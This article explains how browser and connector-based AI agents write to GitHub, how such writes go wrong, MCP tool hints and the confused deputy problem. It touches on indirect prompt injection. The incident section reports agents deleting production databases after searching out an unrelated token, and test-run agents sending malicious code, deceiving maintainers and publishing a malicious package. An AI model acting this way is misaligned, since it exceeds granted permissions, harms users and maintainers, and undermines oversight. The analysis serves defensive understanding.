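# AI agents that write to remote services from the browser: confused deputies, limited permissions and approval

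## How an agent's tool call travels from the browser to GitHub

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions towards a user's goal and the surrounding software carries them out. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with more text. On its own, it can't change anything outside the conversation. The software offers the model a set of functions and runs the ones it picks. The model picks a function by producing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, such as "create an issue" with a project name and a title.

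Many agents work in or through a web browser, and some of their tool calls are remote writes, which change something stored or published on a server outside the user's machine. GitHub, the running example here, is a website where programmers keep code in repositories (project folders with their full history), discuss bugs and requests in threads called issues, and propose code changes through pull requests. Opening an issue is about the smallest write on GitHub, since the user only has to enter a title and some text and click a button. The instruction "open an issue in this repository" can reach GitHub by at least four routes, which differ in whose machine sends the request, whose authority it carries and how much GitHub can find out about the person or program behind it.

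### Sessions, tokens and the browser's own rule

A request can reach GitHub through a form that a person fills in on the website, or through the API (application programming interface), a set of addresses and message formats that GitHub publishes so that other software can read and change things without using the web pages. Either way, each request has to include proof of whose account is acting, because HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, doesn't link a request to earlier ones.

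On the website, the proof is a cookie, a small piece of data that GitHub gives the browser when the user logs in and a login session starts. The browser stores the cookie and automatically sends it with later requests to the same site. Programs that use the API normally send an access token instead, a string that lets anyone who has it act on an account within stated limits. They usually get one through OAuth, a standard procedure in which the program sends the user to the service's own site, the user agrees there to give the program access, and the service issues a token. OAuth has weaknesses, but when it works, the program never handles the user's password.

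A GitHub token has only its owner's capabilities, "further limited by any scopes or permissions granted to the token", according to GitHub's documentation. A scope is a named permission, such as access to repositories.

Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which keeps scripts from one origin (a combination of protocol, domain and port) from reading another origin's data. Without it, a page open in one tab could read the user's mail in another. A site can relax the rule for its own data through cross-origin resource sharing, or CORS. According to the tutorial site JavaScript.info, the browser adds an Origin header to a cross-origin request, naming the site whose script made it, and the server replies with a header that lists which sites may read the response. If the request could do damage, the browser asks the server for permission before sending it.

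### A script in a web page

Suppose a project dashboard on a site other than GitHub has a built-in assistant, and the user has given the page a GitHub token. When the user types an instruction, the model behind the assistant produces a tool call. The page's script turns that call into an HTTP POST request with the token in a header, which submits the data to GitHub's API.

The same-origin policy would ordinarily stop this cross-origin request, but GitHub allows it. GitHub's *Using CORS and JSONP to make cross-origin requests* explains that the API accepts requests from any origin, including requests that carry a token and create, change or delete things. This is less reckless than it sounds, because a page without a token has no account to act on. However, any script running in a page that holds a token can reach it, including a script that shouldn't be there.

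The request leaves from the user's browser, so GitHub receives the token and the name of the originating site. The token identifies the account and the kind of program acting. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, an action outside the web interface leaves an entry with a hash (a fingerprint) of the token, the type of authentication and, where they apply, the scopes. If the token belongs to a GitHub App, which is a registered integration that can act for a user, people viewing the issue also see the user's avatar with the app's badge over it. The security log still names the user as the actor.

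GitHub can determine that a program sent the request, but not whether the user pressed a "report bug" button or a model initiated the report, because the page's script can send an identical request in both cases.

### An agent clicking in the user's session

A browser agent, or a browser extension with permission to control pages, uses GitHub's pages in a browser where the user has already logged in, so it needs neither a token nor GitHub's cooperation. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* describes roughly this procedure: the agent takes the page's DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page), works out what the buttons are for, analyses screenshots, and deduces the coordinates for a simulated mouse click. This is slow, and a late-loading advert that shifts the layout can break the sequence, but it can work on sites that weren't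 designed for agents.

When the agent clicks the button that submits the new issue, the request comes from GitHub's own page, so the same-origin policy doesn't restrict it. The browser attaches the session cookie as it would for the user's own click. The session, unlike a token, has no scopes, so the agent can do nearly anything in the account that the user could do by hand, even though the user asked only for one issue.

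GitHub gets the least information about the agent on this route. Its token records cover actions outside the web interface, so the entry for a click has no token type or app name. GitHub might guess from timing or mouse movement that an agent is acting, as many sites do with bots, but the credential doesn't distinguish the agent from the account's owner. The issue appears under the user's name, as if the user had written it.

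GitHub does label the work of one agent, its own AI assistant Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields that an enterprise's owners see when they filter their log for Copilot: a marker that the actor is an AI agent, the person who started it and, if the event came from an agent session, that session's identifier. GitHub can fill in those fields because it runs the agent. Nothing in the description suggests that somebody else's agent, clicking through the website, would get the same label.

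### A tool that the page offers: WebMCP

Clicking is a poor way for a program to use a website. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, is meant to improve on it by letting a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard by which AI applications find and call tools offered by other servers. MCP matters more for the connector route below.

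*WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) sets out an early design by five engineers with Microsoft and Google addresses. A page's script registers a tool with the browser by supplying a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema (a formal list of the arguments and their types) and a JavaScript function. The browser controls which agents get access. When an agent calls the tool, the function runs inside the page and returns a result, so the agent doesn't need to take a screenshot or guess where to click. InfoQ quotes one early implementer who measured a drop of roughly 90% in the amount of text and image data the model had to process.

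Suppose GitHub's issues page registered a tool for opening issues. The agent would call it with a title and some text, and GitHub's own script would send the request from the user's browser, most likely with the same session cookie that the ordinary form uses. The request would then have the same authority as if the agent had clicked through the form, but the page's code could detect that an agent made the call, because the tool's function ran instead of the form's.

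That information is easy to lose on the way to the server. In an example from Walderman and colleagues, a web form and an agent's tool both call the same function to add a postage stamp to a database. Sharing the function is good programming practice, but the server would receive the same request from a person and from an agent. GitHub's developers would have to write extra code to tell the server which of them made the request. If the tool is on another company's page, such as the dashboard from the first route, GitHub again receives only a token and the name of the site.

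WebMCP is still a proposed standard, under active discussion and subject to change, according to a Chrome for Developers (2026) page last updated on 7 October 2026. From Chrome 149 onwards, sites can join an origin trial, which lets them use the unfinished feature with ordinary visitors for a limited time. Developers can also switch it on for themselves with a browser setting. Since the 2025 proposal, the design has changed to attach the interface to a different browser object, according to InfoQ's report, and site owners can now also turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding a few attributes.

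An agent has to visit a page to discover whether the page offers tools, and a frame embedded from another site cannot register tools unless the surrounding page allows it. Chrome's developers intend these tools for a browser on the user's own machine with a person watching.

Chrome's team last published other browser makers' positions on 9 February 2026. *Ready for Developer Testing* (Chromestatus, 2026) recorded "No signal", meaning neither support nor opposition, for the engines inside Firefox (Gecko) and Safari (WebKit). In the discussion underneath, Tom Jones complained that there had been no security review and expected a "privacy nightmare" for users. Johann Hofmann replied that the team was working through these questions with Chrome's security staff and a group at the W3C, the web's main standards body. He said that this was an early prototype for developers to test and that the team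 had not yet decided to ship it.

### A connector

A connector is a user's stored link between an AI application and a remote service, usually through an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools under the protocol. With a connector, the user types the same instruction into a chat page, but the AI company's own server runs the model and sends the tool call to the MCP server. The user's browser shows the conversation and sends nothing to GitHub. This arrangement is now very common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the connector directory of Claude, the company's assistant, lists over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. GitHub runs its own MCP server, which it made generally available in September 2025 (GitHub, 2025).

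The browser does matter once, when the user sets up the link. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The AI application sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to an authorization server, the party that can issue tokens.
2. The application opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, and the user agrees to the connection.
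3. The browser carries a code back to the application, which exchanges it for an access token.
4. The application attaches the token to every request from then on. The MCP server must check each time that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server in particular.

In step 2, the user gives consent, a one-time decision to connect an application to an account, which doesn't cover any particular action. GitHub's hosted server works with short-lived credentials that refresh automatically, so the user may not see the consent page again for a long time, while the AI company keeps a working credential.

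Once connected, the application requests the MCP server's list of tools and gives the model their names, descriptions and schemas. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompts. It recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but leaves it to each application whether and how to offer that.

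### One call, line by line

Among the tools in version 1.4.0 of its MCP server, GitHub lists `issue_write`, which creates or updates an issue and needs a token with the scope `repo`. The current revision of MCP bears the date 2026-07-28. In that format, a call to open an issue looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
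MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_write

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_write",
    "arguments": {
      "method": "create",
      "owner": "octocat",
      "repo": "garden-planner",
      "title": "Frost warning shows the wrong date",
      "body": "The warning appears one day late."
    },
    "_meta": {
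      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "SomeAssistant",
        "version": "3.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The top block consists of HTTP headers. `Authorization` carries the access token and is the only line in the message that proves whose authority the call has. "Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it. `Accept` indicates that the client can receive the response as either a single object or a stream of updates.

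The last three headers repeat the protocol version, the kind of request and the name of the tool from the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which defines how these messages travel over the web, uses them to let load balancers and gateways between the two ends sort and inspect requests without reading the body. A company's gateway could, for example, block every call to `issue_write`. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match. This matters because the gateway may check only the headers, while the server acts on the body.

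The body follows JSON-RPC, a common format for asking another program to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The outer `method` is the MCP operation, `name` picks the tool and `arguments` holds the tool's input. (The inner `method` belongs to GitHub's tool, which uses it to tell creating an issue from updating one.)

The `_meta` field comes next and contains the protocol version, the name of the client software and a list of the optional features that the client supports. A server must refuse a request that lacks the version or the list of features. The client's name is optional. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains that senders report the name themselves, that the protocol doesn't verify it, and that servers should not rely on it for security decisions.

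The server replies with the same `id`, normally including text for the model, such as confirmation that the issue exists. If the call fails because of something the model might be able to fix, such as a wrongly formatted date, the server returns the error as a tool result. The application should pass this to the model, which can correct the arguments and try again. The server can also request input before completing the call, such as confirmation or a missing detail from the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

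Each request in this revision stands alone. Under the previous revision, dated 2025-11-25, a client had to introduce itself first. The server then gave it a session identifier that every later request had to carry, which tied the client to one copy of the server, as shown in the preview of the change (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) records the removal of both the introduction and the session. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any request can now go to any copy of a server without the copies needing shared storage, and developers had been asking for this to make their servers more reliable and easier to scale. On the day of the release, Anthropic described support as still rolling out across Claude's products.

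The protocol is stateless, which means a server must process each request without inferring anything from earlier ones, even those on the same connection. If a tool needs to keep track of something across calls, such as a shopping basket, the server issues an identifier and the model passes it back with each call. The server should check every time that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

The message above has no required field for the user's instruction, the pages the agent had read before making the call, or the model's reason for choosing this tool, all of which bear on questions of authority. The old sessions didn't supply this information either. The 2026 revision only makes the gap easier to see, because everything the protocol gives the server to judge a call by now fits in one short message.

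GitHub still gets more information about where a request came from when an agent uses a connector than when it clicks a button on the website. GitHub can identify the account and the connected application from the token. A call to GitHub's own MCP server also strongly suggests that a model was involved, since MCP tools exist for models to call, but any program with a valid token can send the same message. If another organisation runs the MCP server, GitHub receives only an ordinary API request from that server.

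### The four routes compared

| Route | Who sends the request | Credential | What GitHub can tell about person or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in a web page | The user's browser, running another site's script | Access token held in the page | A program acted for this account, from this site; a person or a model may have triggered it |
| Agent clicking on GitHub | The user's browser, from GitHub's own page | Login session cookie | Very little; the request looks like the user's own click |
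| WebMCP tool | The user's browser, running a function that the page registered | Session cookie if the page is GitHub's; otherwise usually a token held by the other site | On its own page, that an agent called the tool, if GitHub's code passes this on; on another site's page, the same as for a script |
| Connector | The AI company's server, through an MCP server | Access token stored by the AI company | Which application acted for which account; a model was probably involved |

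Knowing that an agent acted would not show that anything went wrong, because people connect agents to GitHub so that the agents will act, and an issue that an agent opened on request is legitimate. The harder case is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing planted instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. InfoQ reports that the WebMCP proposal warns developers about this risk, which is not limited to WebMCP. An agent may well read the existing issues before opening a new one, and strangers can write issues on a public repository.

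If something the agent has read steers it, the resulting call has the same form as any other. GitHub can check that the token is genuine, that the account may write to the repository, and that the arguments fit the schema, and the call passes all three checks. In most of these routes, the service has no information about why the request was made.

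## What counts as a remote write, and how writes go wrong without an attacker

Tool calls can go wrong even when no attacker has planted instructions. Agents have destroyed the wrong database, and software can send the same request twice. The harm depends mostly on the kind of call. Reading the wrong issue wastes a few seconds, but publishing a private repository can't be fully undone.

### Reads, local changes and remote writes

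A remote write changes what a server outside the user's machine stores or publishes. Opening an issue is a remote write, while listing the open issues is a read because it leaves them unchanged. Reads also leave traces, such as a line in an access log or a higher view count, but the definition ignores these because nobody makes the call to cause them. HTTP similarly treats a request as safe if the client asks for no change, even if the server logs the request.

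The other boundary separates the server from the user's own computer. Programmers who use Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, usually keep a full copy of a repository on their own machine. When an agent commits a change (saves it to the project's history), it alters only that copy, and the user can discard the commit before anybody else sees it. The remote write happens when the agent pushes (sends) the commit to GitHub, where other people can read it and other programs may react to it.

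Local changes can also do permanent harm, as when an agent erases the only copy of a file. Some local folders are effectively remote. If a background program syncs a folder to a cloud drive, deleting a file there on the laptop soon deletes it on the server too.

### Sorting writes by how much harm they can do

Remote writes range from fixing a typo in an issue to deleting a company's data. The most important difference is whether anyone can undo the change. A user who renames an issue can restore the old name, leaving only a line in the issue's history. A backup, if there is one, may restore deleted data. Some changes only look reversible, because the service can restore its own page but can't retrieve what it has already sent elsewhere.

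Correcting a mistake is usually enough if only the user has seen it. But strangers can copy a mistake from a public page, and the user has no record of who did.

A write can also set off other programs. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs jobs when something happens in a repository. Developers define these jobs in workflow files inside the repository. A job might test new code or deploy it, which means installing it on the servers that customers use. An agent that makes a small change to a repository may therefore start a deployment without calling another tool.

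Writes can also go wrong when they are repeated, since software often resends a request that seems to have failed. Setting an issue's title twice has the same result as setting it once, but posting a comment twice leaves two comments.

A write's severity ranking should depend more on its worst property than on the average of its properties. A deletion that nobody notices, triggers nothing else and is safe to repeat is still severe if it destroys the only copy of something. The table below lists writes roughly from mild to severe for a project that tests and deploys its code automatically. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and merging brings the changes from one branch into another.

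| GitHub action | Can someone undo it? | Who sees it? | What can it set off? | What if it runs twice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on an issue | The author can delete it from the page, but not from inboxes | Everyone who can read the repository, and subscribers by email | Notifications; any workflow that reacts to comments | Two comments |
| Open a pull request | Users can close it but can't delete it | Everyone who can read the repository | Notifications, review requests, automatic tests | GitHub refuses a second one for the same branches while the first is open |
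| Delete a branch | Yes, if someone still has the commits | Mostly the people working on the project | Open pull requests from the branch close | The second attempt fails, because the branch has gone |
| Push commits | A later commit can reverse the changes, but the history keeps both | Everyone who can read the repository | Tests, and sometimes a deployment | Nothing new; GitHub already has the commits |
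| Merge into the main branch | As for a push | Everyone who can read the repository, and the software's users after a deployment | Linked issues close; a deployment often starts | The second attempt fails, because the merge has already happened |
| Edit a workflow file | The file, yes; the effects of jobs that have run, often not | Everyone who can read the repository | Later jobs follow the new instructions | No further change |
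| Make a private repository public | The owner can make it private again, but other people's copies remain | Anyone on the internet | Search engines and automated scanners may copy it | No further change |

The order depends on the circumstances. Deleting a branch does little harm if the project has already merged its work, but it can lose a month's commits if the branch held the only copy. A workflow edit ranks high because it changes what GitHub will run later, and those jobs may have access to the project's stored passwords and keys. GitHub's permissions reflect this risk, since a token with the broad `repo` scope also needs the `workflow` scope to change workflow files.

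The last column doesn't follow the ranking. Making a repository public twice is no worse than doing it once, but repeating a minor write, such as posting a comment, creates a duplicate every time.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out whether other people have encountered a certain bug, and the agent pastes a paragraph from a confidential report into another company's search service. The search changes none of the service's content, so it's a read. But the paragraph has left the user's company, and the service may keep it in its logs. It works better to treat disclosure as a separate risk, shared by reads and writes, because counting it as a write would turn nearly every search into one and make the category useless. The Model Context Protocol's specification for tools recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before sending them, to prevent both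 accidental and malicious leaks. A tool's output can also leak information. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns website owners that a read-only tool for listing a user's favourite products still reveals something about the user to any other site that gets access to the tool.

The severity of adding a GitHub label is harder to judge. Labels are short tags such as "bug", and adding one is usually among the smallest writes, since anyone with the right permission can remove it with a click. However, a project can have a workflow that deploys the website whenever somebody adds the label "release". Adding the label is a remote write under the definition either way, but its severity depends on a file in the repository. An agent therefore has to read the project's workflows before it can tell whether the write is trivial, because the tool's name and arguments can be the same in both cases.

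In the third case, the user deletes a comment after the notification emails have gone out. GitHub normally includes the comment's text in the emails it sends to subscribers. Deleting the comment is a second remote write, which removes the text from the page but not from the emails. If the agent posted a customer's phone number, the number would still be in subscribers' inboxes. A comment therefore belongs at the mild end of the table only if its contents are harmless.

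### How tools describe themselves

An AI application that connects to a new server doesn't know in advance what the server's tools do. MCP therefore lets the server attach hints to each tool, which the specification calls annotations. They have been part of the protocol since its revision of March 2025. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project sets out four hints with a true-or-false value, along with examples of what an application might do with them:

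| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Calling the tool again with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
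| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. An application should assume that a tool without hints changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. But many servers provide no hints, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

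The hints only partly match the four properties of a write. `idempotentHint` covers repetition, and `destructiveHint` covers some of what makes a change hard to undo. But making a repository public or posting a comment with a phone number in it destroys nothing, so a developer could honestly mark both as non-destructive. None of the four hints describes the size of the audience or the jobs that a write sets off. `openWorldHint` comes closest, but "outside" could mean beyond the local machine or beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs.

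WebMCP, the proposed interface through which web pages offer tools, also has a `readOnlyHint`, and Chrome for Developers adds a `consequentialHint` for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as booking travel or transferring money. When `consequentialHint` is set, the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. It suits publishing better than `destructiveHint` because it concerns an action's real-world consequences, whether or not data is lost. A third hint, `untrustedContentHint`, marks output that contains text from users or other outside sources. Chrome's guidance has no hint about repeating a call.

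The party offering a tool also writes all of these hints, so a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and delete files anyway. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what an application could do with information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The project compromised by treating every annotation as a hint. Applications must treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and each application decides how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the protocol's Java toolkit, is blunter and tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

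A false hint does most harm when it relaxes a check. If an unknown server marks a destructive tool as read-only, the application may skip the only approval prompt that would have stopped the call. Marking a harmless tool as destructive just causes a needless warning. Cautious hints from an unknown server also add almost nothing, because the defaults already assume the worst. Hints that relax a check would save the user time, but an application can't accept them from a server it doesn't trust.

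A company that runs its own MCP servers has good reason to believe its own labels. According to the Model Context Protocol project, however, most applications trust any server the user has installed. This seems a weak basis for trust, since people install software because they want what it offers, often without knowing how it works. A server the user has already approved can also often change its capabilities without asking for approval again, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

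Even a truthful hint describes the tool in general, not the particular call. The `issue_write` tool on GitHub's server both creates and updates issues, so one set of hints has to cover adding a new issue and overwriting the text of an old one. GitHub's developers also can't know, when they write the hints, which projects deploy automatically when a label is added.

When a user needs a guarantee, the Model Context Protocol project recommends controls that work even if the server gives false information, such as network restrictions or sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment). GitHub's server offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on by March 2026. At that time, five proposals for new or related annotations were open, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after finding gaps in live use.

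### When the same write runs twice

Suppose an agent opens an issue through a connector and the network fails at a bad moment:

1. The application sends the call to the MCP server with the `id` 7.
2. The MCP server passes the request on, and GitHub creates issue 41.
3. The connection breaks before the reply gets back to the application.
4. The application gives up waiting and sends the same call again, with the `id` 8.
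5. GitHub creates issue 42, with the same title and text.

Only the network failed. At step 4, the application has received no reply, and nothing shows whether the request or the reply was lost. Repeating the request is right if it never arrived, but creates a duplicate if only the reply was lost.

The previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allowed a server to let an application reconnect to a broken response stream and collect the messages it had missed. The July 2026 revision removed this feature, according to the protocol's list of changes. A broken stream now loses the request, and the application has to send it again with a new `id`. The server therefore can't use the `id` to recognise the repeat, so the server and application can both follow the rules exactly and still create the same issue twice.

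Under this revision of the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, a server must now treat a closed response stream as a cancellation. It should then stop work "as soon as practical" and must send nothing further about that request. By then GitHub may already have created the issue, and the application won't receive confirmation. If a tool performs several steps, for example creating a branch, committing a file and opening a pull request, a dropped connection could leave the branch and commit in place but no pull request. A simple retry might then fail because the branch already exists.

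The protocol also has applications repeat calls when nothing has failed. If a server asks a question during a call, the application answers by sending the original call again. This is fine if the server waits for the answer before writing, but a server that creates an issue and then asks which label to add could create the issue twice.

Repeating an operation is safe if it is idempotent, meaning that running it several times leaves the same result as running it once. The NSA noted in May 2026 that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP", which leaves it to the underlying JSON-RPC and message-queue specifications. In practice, the job falls to client-side developers, who may do it badly or overlook it. MCP's July revision didn't add a check for duplicates. JSON-RPC doesn't help much either, because its `id` doesn't guarantee that the server will run the request only once.

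An idempotent write can still do harm. Deleting a database is idempotent because a second deletion has no further effect. Retrying an idempotent write can also undo changes that other people made between the two attempts. If an agent closes an issue and a colleague reopens it, a delayed retry from the agent closes it again.

Payment services prevent duplicates with a well-tested method, the idempotency key. The client generates a unique string for each intended action and sends it with every attempt. If the server has already received that string, it returns the first result without repeating the action. An MCP tool could accept such a key as an ordinary argument. The software around the model should generate the key, because a model that retries after an error may well write a new key or a slightly different title, and then no simple comparison will catch the duplicate.

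Without a key, the application can check whether the first write succeeded before it retries, for example by listing the newest issues and looking for one with the right title and author. This catches most duplicates, but it can still miss one if the original request is slow and arrives after the check. A maintainer can quickly clear up a duplicate bug report, but a duplicate payment or deployment is much worse.

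### Harmful writes with no outsider involved

Most documented accidents are simpler than a lost reply. The agent sends one request, the server carries it out, and the request was a mistake. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for such problems, and its count can't give an accident rate without the number of tasks that went well. The count is still enough to show that the cases below aren't isolated.

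The best documented case is an AI agent's deletion of a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which retells the founder's account, the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. It lacked permission for this, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

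PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The founder complained that it also had authority over everything else in Railway's API, including deleting volumes, and that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token. The volume held the live production database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine and that the API honoured the request as it would have honoured one from a person's command line. The agent ran in a code editor rather than a browser, but its request reached the server in the same form as the token-bearing requests in the routes to GitHub. The NSA makes a complaint similar to the founder's about blanket repository access through GitHub's MCP server.

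The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The mention of data loss probably reflects the situation before the recovery, because Abdelwahab reports that Railway restored the database and that the customer has all its data back. The deletion would have been much easier to reverse if the agent had made it through Railway's website. Tom's Hardware reports that the dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the API, which the agent used, deleted them at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

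Three months later, a developer lost data without the agent hunting for a token. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it. The title quotes the message in which the agent itself reported the error, roughly "The database is destroyed. It's my fault". Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames unrestricted permissions. Destroying a test database is often a normal step in software development, and the same command would have been fine there. A warning based only on the kind of action would have appeared for both databases, and a developer who had clicked through it many times for the test database might not have noticed the different name.

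The case of Claude Mythos 5 and an open-source project on GitHub is harder to call an accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set agents a hard cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately run without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and that the testers had intentionally given it internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, though no outsider had told it to.

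The most serious of these, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, was a pull request containing malicious code, which the agent sent to a real public project and tried to get accepted by deceiving the maintainers. The agent needed no special permission to send it, because GitHub generally lets any account propose a change to a public project. Accepting the change takes a permission that the agent didn't have, and a human maintainer refused the change. The project's safety depended on this difference between proposing a change and accepting it, which the table shows in its "pull request" and "merge" rows.

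On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible within the rules, but in others the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, and the investigation found no real-world harm. AISI cautions that the conditions were very specific and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

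Anthropic's preliminary explanation for this case, and for three others it had reported on 30 July, is that the models reasoned their way around evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. It suspects that training tasks that reward cheating contribute to this behavior. To test the idea, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that reward cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other systems to complete its task, while the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations didn't misbehave as much. This result supports the suspicion but, as Anthropic acknowledges, doesn't settle what happened in the AISI runs.

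In one of the July cases, described in the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* entry, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code, during a test with the security company Irregular. PyPI doesn't normally have a maintainer who approves each new package, so the publication took effect before anyone could refuse it, more like a merge than a pull request. The package was available for about an hour. Taking it down stopped new installations, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

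## The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for a party that lacks that authority. No outsider asked for the harmful writes in the accidents above, but an outsider who wants one may not need to steal a password or break into a server, because a program that already has permission can sometimes be led to make it. The term is nearly forty years old and comes from a story about a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into a form a computer can run.

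### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story". It happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record this in a file in SYSX called STAT.
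3. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.
4. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information.
5. A user who had learned that name gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

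It's hard to say which part was at fault. The compiler put the output where the user asked, as it was supposed to. It could have refused to write in other directories, but people found it useful to be able to do that. A ban on SYSX alone would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there, and a ban on BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff added the licence for an unrelated purpose, and to notice this they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

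Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use for a request. If the compiler asked for BILL under the user's authority, the request would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one to use for a given write.

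### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into four conditions. A principal is anyone or anything that can hold permissions, such as a person or a program. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource, for example (write, BILL), and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that principal p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

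1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In Hardy's case, U is the person at the terminal and D is the compiler. The definition doesn't require bad intentions, so it also covers a user who typed BILL by mistake.

Taken literally, the definition also covers much ordinary cooperation. Suppose a stranger on GitHub asks for a typo to be corrected, and a maintainer (someone who looks after the project and can change its code) corrects it. The request causes the maintainer to use a privilege the stranger lacks, but neither of them is confused.

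Rajani, Garg and Rezk ran into the same difficulty in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which gives what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. A program meets the definition if, for every sensitive location, the attacker either can't influence what the program writes there or could have written it directly. But by this test even normal billing is an attack, since a user who compiles a longer program changes a bill that the user can't write directly. They therefore let a programmer mark part of a program as "endorsed", meaning that it is supposed to act on somebody else's input. The maintainer who corrects the typo has in effect endorsed the stranger's request, but when an agent acts on a request, it is often unclear whether anybody has endorsed it.

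### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to every request a program makes, whoever prompted the request. The licence applied automatically whenever the compiler named a file in SYSX, even if the user had supplied the name.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging output instead of typing a file name. A user without access to BILL has no capability for BILL to give, so the compiler doesn't have to check the user's access.

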